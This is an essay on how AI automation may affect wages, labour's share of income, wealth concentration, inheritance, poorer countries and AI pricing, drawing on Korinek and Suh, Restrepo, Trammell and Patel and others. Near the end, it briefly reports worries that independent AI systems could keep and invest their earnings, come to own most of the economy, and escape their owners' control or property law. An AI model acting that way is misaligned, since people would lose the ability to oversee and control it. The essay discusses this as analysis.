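Six cents might also buy more than it does now. If machines make the food, clothes and houses, prices will fall as machine work gets cheaper. How much the clerk can buy then depends on how many goods a machine's time is worth, which depends on how scarce and productive machines have become. The models below apply this to the whole economy.

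### Why wages could collapse before full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. A unit of capital does the tasks below the threshold exactly as well as a worker. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

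Automating a task affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over work from scarce people, and this makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. In the model, wages rise at first because the effect of higher output is larger, then fall once the effect of crowding outweighs it.

Workers lose their advantage over machines before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh show that this happens when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), whatever the elasticity between tasks. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one of their illustrations, with that much capital and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. Once workers have lost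 their advantage, output is *A*(*K* + *L*), where *A* is the productivity of either a worker or a machine. A worker then adds as much as one more machine and earns *A*. The low elasticities in the historical studies therefore don't rule out a collapse in wages.

Investment can delay or prevent a collapse in wages, because more machines per worker make workers scarcer. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the race.

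| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many vanish quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

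The starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls by nearly two thirds to 0.5 in the collapse. In the baseline scenario, the economy then grows by 18 per cent a year while the wage stays the same, so labour's share of output shrinks towards zero. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 5- and 20-year periods come from a 2023 guess by Hinton, and the model leaves out the time firms and workers need to adjust.

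If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast the other tasks are automated. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest when the human-only tasks shrink by 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow but lag behind output, so labour's share of income falls. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up with automation, and wages stagnate at the level of a machine's earnings.

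Two changes to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, wages eventually collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario. But if AI also automates research, *A* rises, and wages rise with it while the labour share falls. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but did not build a model that combines them.

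### A wage with a ceiling

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic result for wages but an equally pessimistic one for labour's share of income. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes two main assumptions: AI becomes able to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. People may still do tasks that AI could do, because compute has other uses.

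He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production, logistics and science are possible bottlenecks, while hospitality, design and the arts may be supplementary. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside it. Output then depends on the sum of compute and labour, rather than requiring both, and grows as fast as compute does.

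If machines can do all the work, a person earns the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of somebody's work takes 1,000 units of compute, and a unit of compute produces 2 cents of output, the wage is $20 an hour. People doing supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would automate the job. Wages therefore stay positive but have a ceiling, and labour's share of income falls to zero as compute grows.

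Restrepo's figures suggest that this endpoint is a long way off. He cites an estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in early 2023. At the low end of the estimates he uses, eight billion human brains could perform about 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as many. But he also cites a long-run limit for computers of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison.

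More surprisingly, he finds that total wages are at least as high as before AI. Imagine that a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to. They would produce what 1 per cent of workers earned before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, but competitive markets already allocate work so that no such move can raise output. So total wages can't be lower. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly while others gained.

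*Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo's paper, calls the gains to workers "much less assured" (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025). Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI or computers, but workers today already benefit from partial automation and could lose that benefit. His proof also fails, as he acknowledges, if production needs other scarce resources, because workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete for them. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources.

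Restrepo's guarantee is consistent with a large fall from present wages, as Korinek and Suh's model shows. In the model, a worker earns *A* when machines can do nothing and *A* again when they can do everything. Wages are higher in between, when machines can do some of the work, as they can today. Full automation removes that gain. Moving to a zone without AI would not help, because workers there would still need ordinary machines, and the rent of a machine more than triples once machines can do everything.

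Wages during the transition to full automation depend on what holds it back. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects employers to automate tasks gradually and total wages to rise throughout, though individual occupations have bad spells. If compute is plentiful and AI's limited abilities hold automation back, each new ability spreads at once. The pay of the people affected can then drop suddenly, while people with skills AI still lacks earn large temporary premiums. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need.

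Restrepo's model also allows wages to grow if AI does science. Discoveries raise the productivity of both people and compute, so in his formula wages rise in step with technology. Output rises faster because compute is also growing, and the labour share still goes to zero. Most people could then become steadily richer while receiving a shrinking share of output.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if the better performer has something more valuable to do. The economist Noah Smith popularized the argument and returned to it in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He says readers misunderstood him, and that he claimed well-paid work for everyone is possible however good AI gets, not that it is certain.

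Suppose an hour of computing on a group of chips can either earn $200 in drug research or produce ten patient notes. Each note then costs $20 in lost research, even if the electricity costs almost nothing. A nurse who can write two notes an hour saves the hospital $40 and could earn up to that much, although the chips work five times as fast. When a reader objected that AI would become extremely cheap, Smith replied on Noahpinion that a lower physical cost does not reduce the opportunity cost, the value of what the chips could have done instead. If the chips become ten times better at both research and notes, each note still costs $20.

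The nurse's wage in this example depends on chips being more valuable in other work. If there are so many chips that the last one adds only $2 of value an hour, a note costs 20 cents and the nurse can earn at most 40 cents an hour. If chips instead become ten times better at writing notes but no better at other work, the most the nurse can earn falls to $4 an hour.

Comparative advantage does not reserve essential work for people either. Restrepo points out that if AI did some bottleneck tasks and people did the others, AI's output would keep growing while human output stayed fixed and held back the whole economy. It would then be worth using compute for the human tasks too.

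So comparative advantage secures some work for people, but it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle would still hold in a world where people do a few leftover tasks for a fraction of today's pay.

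Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that pay could fall below what a person needs to live. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall further than in the main version if the supply of minerals is fixed. Each added machine then has fewer minerals to work with, so one more worker adds less and less output. With the parameter values they use, the wage settles at 0.14 units of output, compared with 0.5 when minerals do not limit production. The model does not specify what food and housing cost, so it does not establish whether a person could live on 0.14.

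Scarce compute would protect wages while it lasted, and Thompson and colleagues give reasons to think it could last for some time. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they grant that better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and report that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. These arguments support a slow transition but are little help in predicting wages at the end of it.

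### Work that stays human

People may also refuse or neglect to automate some work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, that society may reserve for humans even after machines can do them. In their model, wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs, because human tasks complement everything else and become more valuable as machine-made goods become abundant.

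Governments could also reserve work for people by limiting automation. In a version of the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh have a government set the pace of automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. It lets automation run freely until year 14 and then holds it back. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. This rapidly growing loss would fall on everyone, including workers who might do better with a share of the larger output.

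Work that stays human only because it is too unimportant to automate offers less protection. Restrepo presents it as an intriguing possibility that most human work will be left to people for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported his paper as predicting this outcome because the work "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". In his model, the work stays human because so many people can do it that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. People in these jobs would keep familiar work, but their wages would not rise along with output.

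A stronger objection is that customers may want a human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, identifies the "relational sector" as one thing that may stay scarce. This sector consists of services in which part of what people buy is contact with another person. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Chess supports their point, since people still follow human champions decades after computers began beating the best players.

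Demand for human services could support wages, but how much depends on the share of income people spend on them. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and people spend 20 per cent of their income on human services, all of which goes to workers. The labour share falls from two thirds to 20 per cent, but the average wage triples. If they spend only 2 per cent, the average wage falls by 70 per cent. Among the objections, only demand for human services could secure work, good wages and a stable labour share all at once, provided that it is large and grows as fast as income.

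There are two reasons to doubt that demand for human workers in particular would be large enough to sustain wages. First, people may not keep preferring humans. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as a team of the world's best were available at any hour, or keep a sick child from better care because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh note that robots may become hard to distinguish from people. Second, such work can pay very unevenly. In chess, for example, a few champions can entertain millions of viewers. A large sector would need work that one person can do only for a few others, such as teaching small classes or caring for the old.

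### Would the labour share reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) responds to Trammell and Patel, who expect almost all income to go to owners of capital. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. He argues that this would require either machines that replace workers perfectly in everything or capital that keeps growing without limit. In a less extreme outcome, capital takes perhaps 70 per cent of income and workers still matter.

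Capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to be worth buying. Investors need perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year to compensate them for waiting, plus enough to cover the machine's loss of value. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's chips are better. Albrecht considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible, so a machine would have to earn about 33 per cent of its price every year, however many machines already existed. Rapid progress makes workers easier to replace, but it also raises the return a machine must earn.

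Korinek and Suh's model assumes that a machine produces 50 per cent of its cost each year, even when machines are abundant, and loses 10 per cent of its value. With Albrecht's figure of a 30 per cent loss, growth after full automation slows from 18 to 8 per cent a year, but the labour share still falls towards zero. If a machine also produces only 30 per cent of its cost each year, investors stop adding machines and the labour share settles above zero. The outcome therefore depends on how much machines produce when they are abundant, which nobody knows. Albrecht has shown that a zero labour share is uncertain, but not that it is unlikely.

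His account of perfect substitution is weaker. He treats it as an extreme case in which labour becomes worthless, but in Korinek and Suh's model workers and machines become interchangeable at the margin even while only people can do some tasks. The workers' labour still has value, because they earn what a machine earns.

If Albrecht is right, workers' share of income has some protection, but their wages have less. A capital share of 70 per cent would leave labour with 30 per cent, and wages would exceed today's only if output per worker more than doubled. New chips that make old ones obsolete also make machine work cheaper, which lowers the most that employers would pay a person for any job machines can do.

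Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most optimistic reply in *Life after work*. They predict that full automation could push wages below subsistence and still make most people vastly better off, because people also earn income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, builds automation and has an interest in this conclusion. The wage models don't contradict it, but only people who own investments or have a claim on somebody else's would benefit.

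## Would those who own capital pull further ahead?

When most income comes from machines, it matters less who has a good job and more who owns the machines. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a shock, such as a great war or a spendthrift heir, breaks up the fortunes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because full automation would remove a brake that has limited this concentration.

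### Why the spiral probably failed in the past

Piketty observes that the rich save a larger part of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Owners of large fortunes can hire better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. For example, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

Ownership therefore tends to concentrate, but this makes incomes much more unequal only if the assets earn a large share of national income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, with very little effect on inequality. Capital has historically earned 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries. Piketty's spiral requires that share to rise as the rich accumulate capital.

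To show why it probably did not, Trammell and Patel imagine a desert in which a small group owns every oasis. Water is scarce, so the owners earn a lot from it. An owner who digs one more well earns more and lowers the price of water only slightly. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, so they earn less in total and the people who drink the water gain. Capital has followed a similar pattern because production also requires workers. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, accumulating capital raises wages and lowers the owners' total income. Saving by the rich therefore limited its own effect on inequality, although inequality could still grow for other reasons.

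Piketty's evidence to the contrary is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped too. On the view he disputes, scarcity should have raised it. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily then. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, adjusted for depreciation and changing prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions. Their argument from growth is harder to answer. If capital could already do without workers, factories could in effect multiply by themselves, and each invention would speed up growth permanently. Yet the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

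### What full automation would change

A robot that needs no operator stays useful however many other robots there are, so extra saving barely lowers the return on capital. Owners as a group can then keep getting richer by saving more. Albrecht's doubts about whether capital would take all income apply here too, but this effect would still matter if capital took a much larger share than it does today.

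If all income came from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain. Trammell first used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and replaced it in January 2026 after UBS took the report offline. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

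The income Gini would be 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets, but the rich own more of the assets that automation would make valuable. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for these holdings is above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

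The poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City does not help produce chips, robots or energy, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would bid up its price as they might for a beautiful beach. It also contains little land, whereas the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners would still have somewhere to live, which is worth a great deal to a person without wages, but their homes would not rise in value with the rest of the economy.

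### A taste for human work

Trammell later tested the assumption that workers would stop being scarce in any way that mattered. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, starts from a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of goods that only people can provide, such as live performances, and *e* is about 2.72. Machines can supply up to ten points of satisfaction and people at most one. Even so, this mild preference can keep labour's share of income high. Suppose each consumer gets one unit of human-made goods. With two units of machine-made goods, 12 per cent of spending goes to people. With five units it is 52 per cent, and with ten it is 99 per cent, because consumers have by then had their fill of what machines make.

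Trammell doubts that people will ever have everything they want, since inventors keep coming up with new things to want. Coca-Cola Original accounted for over half of American soda sales in 1940 and accounts for under a fifth today. Americans now drink far more soda, but they spread the extra over new brands. Human performers also compete for their audience's time, and people who spend an evening at a concert could miss better entertainment by machines. Some rich people, such as philanthropists and those who want to top the wealth rankings, may never run out of uses for capital. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it, and he calls his case a collection of arguments "of varying rigor".

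### How fortunes would drift apart

After full automation, if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided disasters, all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Inequality would then stay at the level the transition produced. Trammell and Patel illustrate that level with an income Gini of 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

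Small differences in returns would make the gap widen for ever. Suppose one family starts with $1 billion and earns 10 per cent a year, while another starts with $100,000 and earns 8 per cent. If neither spends anything, after 50 years the first has $117 billion and the second has $4.7 million. The first family was 10,000 times as rich as the second and is now about 25,000 times as rich. After a century it is more than 60,000 times as rich.

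Differences in saving have the same effect. If both families earn 8 per cent but the poorer one spends a quarter of its return, its fortune grows by 6 per cent a year, and the ratio between their fortunes again grows about 2.5-fold in 50 years. Returns may also be much higher in an automated economy, which would make the ratio grow faster. If the two fortunes grew by 30 and 24 per cent a year, the ratio would grow more than tenfold in the same period. In all these cases the poorer family becomes rich by today's standards, but a family that starts with nothing and receives no wages or payments from others still has nothing.

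The rich can expect higher returns mainly because some investments have fixed costs. Investigating a private company takes about the same work whether the stake is small or large, so it is worthwhile only for a large investor. New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, and those gains go to founders, early employees and a few investment funds. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise mostly to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets, which outsiders find hard to value and which a firm may not want to describe in public. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to go public just to raise money from everyone else.

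Trammell and Patel's example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, but savers can now buy shares in SpaceX, which includes xAI, and in Anthropic. Earlier investors had already collected the gains from Anthropic's steepest growth, however. AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. Trammell and Patel describe a race between these improvements and the trend towards private ownership, and they doubt that the gap would vanish.

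Attitudes to risk would matter too. The Kelly rule is a formula for investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means taking good risks without staking so much that a run of losses is ruinous. Suppose a repeated bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise loses it. The rule is to stake 20 per cent of one's wealth each time, which typically makes the fortune grow by 2 per cent a round. Someone who stakes half their wealth each time typically loses about 3 per cent a round, even though the odds are favourable. Given enough time and equal saving, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule would end up with almost all the wealth.

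### Inheritance

Today wages let each generation catch up with the one before. Young people save part of their pay and own capital by the time they retire. Their savings then provide the tools for the next generation of workers. Under full automation, the young would have little income to save from. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents have per child and what fraction they pass on. Parents could no longer make up for a small legacy by giving their children a good education or useful skills. The spread of education, which Meade counted as a spread of capital, would therefore do much less to even out incomes.

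Heirs who squander their money have always been one limit on old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect them to be the only limit in an automated economy, and they think a family that spent its capital could essentially never recover. Wealthy parents would therefore have good reason to restrict how quickly their children can spend an inheritance. Family trusts can already do this, and an AI manager of the kind Christiano described could enforce the limits more faithfully. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law generally requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning many times as much.

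Longer lives would create another gap. If parents kept their capital until they died, their children might spend most of their lives comparatively poor and become orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades. Parents who foresaw this could hand over money earlier, so the outcome depends on inheritance customs, which may well change.

### Countries that own little AI

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Poor countries can grow by importing existing machines and methods that make their underused workers more productive, while rich countries need new technology. Poor countries would lose this advantage if machines no longer needed workers. Trammell and Patel expect that each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person.

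Poorer countries could lose well before full automation. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a country that owns no capital and depends on exporting labour-intensive goods such as textiles. World output is *Y* = *K*ᵃ*L*¹⁻ᵃ, and workers receive the fraction 1 − *a* of it. Automation raises *a*, and so lowers workers' share, because capital takes over part of the work.

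Suppose the world has three units of capital per unit of labour, and *a* rises from one third to one half. Output per unit of labour rises from 1.44 to 1.73, or 20 per cent. Pay per unit of labour falls from 0.96 to 0.87, or 10 per cent, and the exporting country's income falls with it. With more than about 5.6 units of capital per unit of labour, the same change would have raised pay, because workers would have been scarce enough to gain from the higher output. Korinek and Stiglitz, much like Korinek and Suh, find that further investment can restore wages unless land and minerals run short. But if machines replace workers perfectly, the long-run gains in Korinek and Stiglitz's model go to the owners of natural resources.

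The countries of East Asia grew rich by starting with cheap labour and moving up to more complex products. Half a century ago, South Korea built factories even though economists advised it to keep growing rice. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that AI will remove the first step, because the jobs that companies move abroad are often the easiest to automate, and highly automated factories can return to rich countries. They think China has already moved far enough to be among the winners. They acknowledge that the pace is uncertain. Part of the problem also predates AI, since manufacturing's share of employment was already falling worldwide.

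A country can also lose income when foreigners own the AI, even if its production grows. Its domestic product is what people and machines produce inside its borders, while its national income is what its residents receive. For example, a country might produce 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to local owners. A foreign company's AI then does half of the paid work, and the displaced workers find no other jobs. Production rises to 120, but wages fall to 30 and local owners still receive 40, so the foreign company receives 50. Domestic product has grown by 20 per cent, but national income has fallen by 30 per cent. If the AI runs in a data centre abroad, the payments for it are imports, and even domestic product may fall.

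AI is likely to create such rents because developing it costs a great deal, while supplying one more customer costs little. A few firms can therefore serve the whole world, and the rents go to what Korinek and Stiglitz call "superstar countries". A government can tax winners within its borders to help the losers, but no institution can make winners in one country compensate losers in another, and voters in the winning country may see no reason to.

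Natural resources would help some poorer countries, though perhaps not for a long time. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But by the figures Trammell and Patel use, natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. They expect resources' share of income to approach 100 per cent only once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

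### Would fortunes stay fixed?

The blogger L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) imagines a future in which wealth inequality stays fixed rather than widening. Everyone can consult an equally good AI adviser, so everyone earns the same return. Nobody can get rich by starting a company, because AI does that better too. All fortunes therefore grow at the same rate once AI takes over, and people in the far future owe their rank to relatives who, for example, worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander summarises and tests this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

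L Rudolf L disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether the rich would keep earning more than others. In either case, someone with no capital could not catch up. L Rudolf L has since stressed that he is less concerned about inequality between people than about AI reducing society's incentives to care about people at all.

Alexander lists eight things that could disrupt a fixed distribution of wealth, several of which he calls science fiction. He thinks taxes are the most realistic of them on Earth. If taxes push the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy, old fortunes shrink relative to the economy. With a return of 10 per cent, growth of 8 per cent and a 30 per cent tax on returns, a fortune grows by 7 per cent a year and falls to 63 per cent of its relative size in 50 years. Voters who now tolerate the rich as a source of growth might be less patient with rich people who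 live forever and don't work. This argument is sound if voters still control the government.

Large families offer less hope of breaking up fortunes. Four children who share a fortune equally each get a quarter, and in the past this reduced many dynasties to the middle class. At a return of 3 per cent a year, a fortune grows 2.4-fold in 30 years, so each child ends up with 61 per cent of what the parents had. At 10 per cent, it grows 17-fold, and each child ends up over four times as rich as the parents. Alexander also expects some plutocrats not to divide their wealth at all.

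He makes the opposite point with a universal basic income of $50,000. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year of superintelligence, somebody who invested half of the payment would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment. Equal payments would create new inequality between savers and spenders, and later between the old, who would have had centuries to invest, and the young. The saver would be rich but proportionally no closer to the richest, since $1 billion would have become $1 trillion over the same year.

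By January 2026 Alexander thought the danger was smaller. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* he calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for all. He jokes that even then the poor would own moons, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. His serious point is that a small share of such fortunes would end material poverty. But he doesn't estimate how likely capture by oligarchs is, and nonplus's guess of 23 per cent for control by a few people is not tiny. One reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also objected that Alexander relies on the rich staying generous towards strangers through a period of great cultural change.

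### Would today's owners keep their place?

The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, and lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. In 2024, the blogger Beren Millidge used this history to argue that owning today's capital does not guarantee owning tomorrow's. The aristocracy's wealth was in farmland, while the new wealth came from factories and railways that newcomers built. Investors could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happened in firms that did not exist yet or needed little outside money. Index funds today also miss most start-ups, because they hold shares in established companies.

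Millidge also calculates that if existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share of the total shrinks by up to 1 per cent a round, and after 69 rounds they may hold only half. He thinks they probably capture less than 50 per cent of new wealth. At 50 per cent, and with growth so fast that old wealth is a negligible part of the total, their share would fall below 1 per cent after seven rounds. Fast growth would also make the rounds shorter.

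This is a good reason to doubt Trammell and Patel's prediction that those who are richest at the transition would own nearly everything forever. But it doesn't suggest that ownership would be broader, because the newcomers could be just as few. Modern incumbents can also buy stakes in their challengers, which most landowners did not do. Google, for example, owns a large stake in Anthropic. That weakens the argument of a reader of L Rudolf L's essay, who cited Google as proof that upstarts can win because it invented the basic design behind today's language models and still fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

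Millidge worries mainly that independent AI systems could keep part of what they produce, invest it and gradually own most of the economy, while people became richer in absolute terms but lost control. Human shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know the business better, and AI managers would know far more. He notes, however, that companies have little direct incentive to build AI that works for itself instead of its owners. If AI obeys its owners, as people who fear private ownership assume, the new wealth that existing owners fail to capture goes to other people, such as founders and managers, rather than to machines.

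### Would property survive at all?

TheZvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises as "basic math" but thinks the premises are absurd. He says they assume that people will keep owning most capital, manage it sensibly among far smarter machines, and have courts that respect claims of any size. He argues that if the law let AI systems own property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly all of it, and that AI systems would struggle to do business if it didn't. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared property claims against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post, attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that such capable machines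 would still be bound by the property laws of 2025.

These objections are strongest if AI does not obey anyone. An obedient superintelligence would be very good at defending its owner's property. The main threat to owners would then be whoever commanded the strongest AI, perhaps a government. Seizing property could concentrate wealth further as easily as spread it.

TheZvi also asks why inequality should matter if everybody is comfortable. He would gladly accept a life a thousand times richer and free of ageing, even if others owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into power over other people. If a small group kept control of both the AI and the state, he would expect it to share some of the wealth but not the control.

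## Would competition and cheap goods spread the gains anyway?

Supporters of free markets argue that the owners of a useful technology rarely keep most of its value. Rivals copy it and undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supply, so most of the benefit goes to users. If this holds for AI, a few firms could own all of it and everyone else would still gain.

### Who kept the value of past inventions

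Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and the actual price. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay up to $500 to have a lease drafted, and an AI company does it for $20 and spends $5 on computing. The shopkeeper gains $480 and the company gains $15. If a rival offers the same lease for $8 with the same computing cost, the shopkeeper gains $492 and the rival gains $3. A monopolist who knew the shopkeeper's limit could charge $499 and gain $494. The total gain is $495 in all three cases, and competition changes only how the buyer and seller split it.

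In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how American businesses and their customers divided the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that producers kept only a "minuscule fraction", which NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts at about 2.2 per cent. Innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and competition then reduces their share by about 20 per cent a year. At those rates, an invention that saves its users $100 a year would earn its maker $7 in the first year, $2.29 in the sixth and 75 cents in the eleventh.

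This is a good reason to expect users to gain a lot from AI, but it does not follow that owners would gain little. Nordhaus counted only profits beyond the normal return on an investment. Capital as a whole received about a third of national income over the same decades, and people could afford the new goods because most of the rest went to wages. Under full automation, competition could eliminate the extra profits of AI companies while the ordinary return on machines made up nearly all income. Competition would also make machine work cheaper, which would lower the most an employer would pay a person to do the same work. Competition therefore explains why goods would be cheap much better than it explains how people without assets would pay for them.

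### Is AI getting cheaper?

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a small unit of text. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and late 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, by one measure from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of ability, measured by a given test score, had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

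Cheaper tokens do not always make tasks cheaper, because newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent but the model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while running the newest models on the same tests became more expensive. People content with last year's quality save a great deal, but those who must keep up with rivals may pay more each year. Some recent models have reversed that rise. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

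Customers pay extra for the best models. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money customers spent there.

Competition has therefore made ordinary AI very cheap, but the best AI still sells at a premium. An early estimate suggests that users gain far more than they pay. In August 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, while its main sellers took in about $7 billion in American revenue. They based the $97 billion on how much people said they would have to be paid to go without the tools for a month. Such answers are rough, and sellers were then charging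 little or nothing to attract users, which may not last.

### Where the profits collect

The AI supply chain runs from chip designers to data centre operators, model developers and application builders, and the chip designers make the largest profits. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) was 74.8 per cent, slightly higher than a year earlier.

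Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic told investors knowledge workers did over $40 trillion worth of work in 2025. If AI raised that value by a quarter, and all the technology's suppliers together kept Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent of the gain, they would share $220 billion a year. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter is equivalent to $261 billion a year. Some of that is an ordinary return rather than rent, but suppliers still seem to be keeping a far larger share than innovators did in the past.

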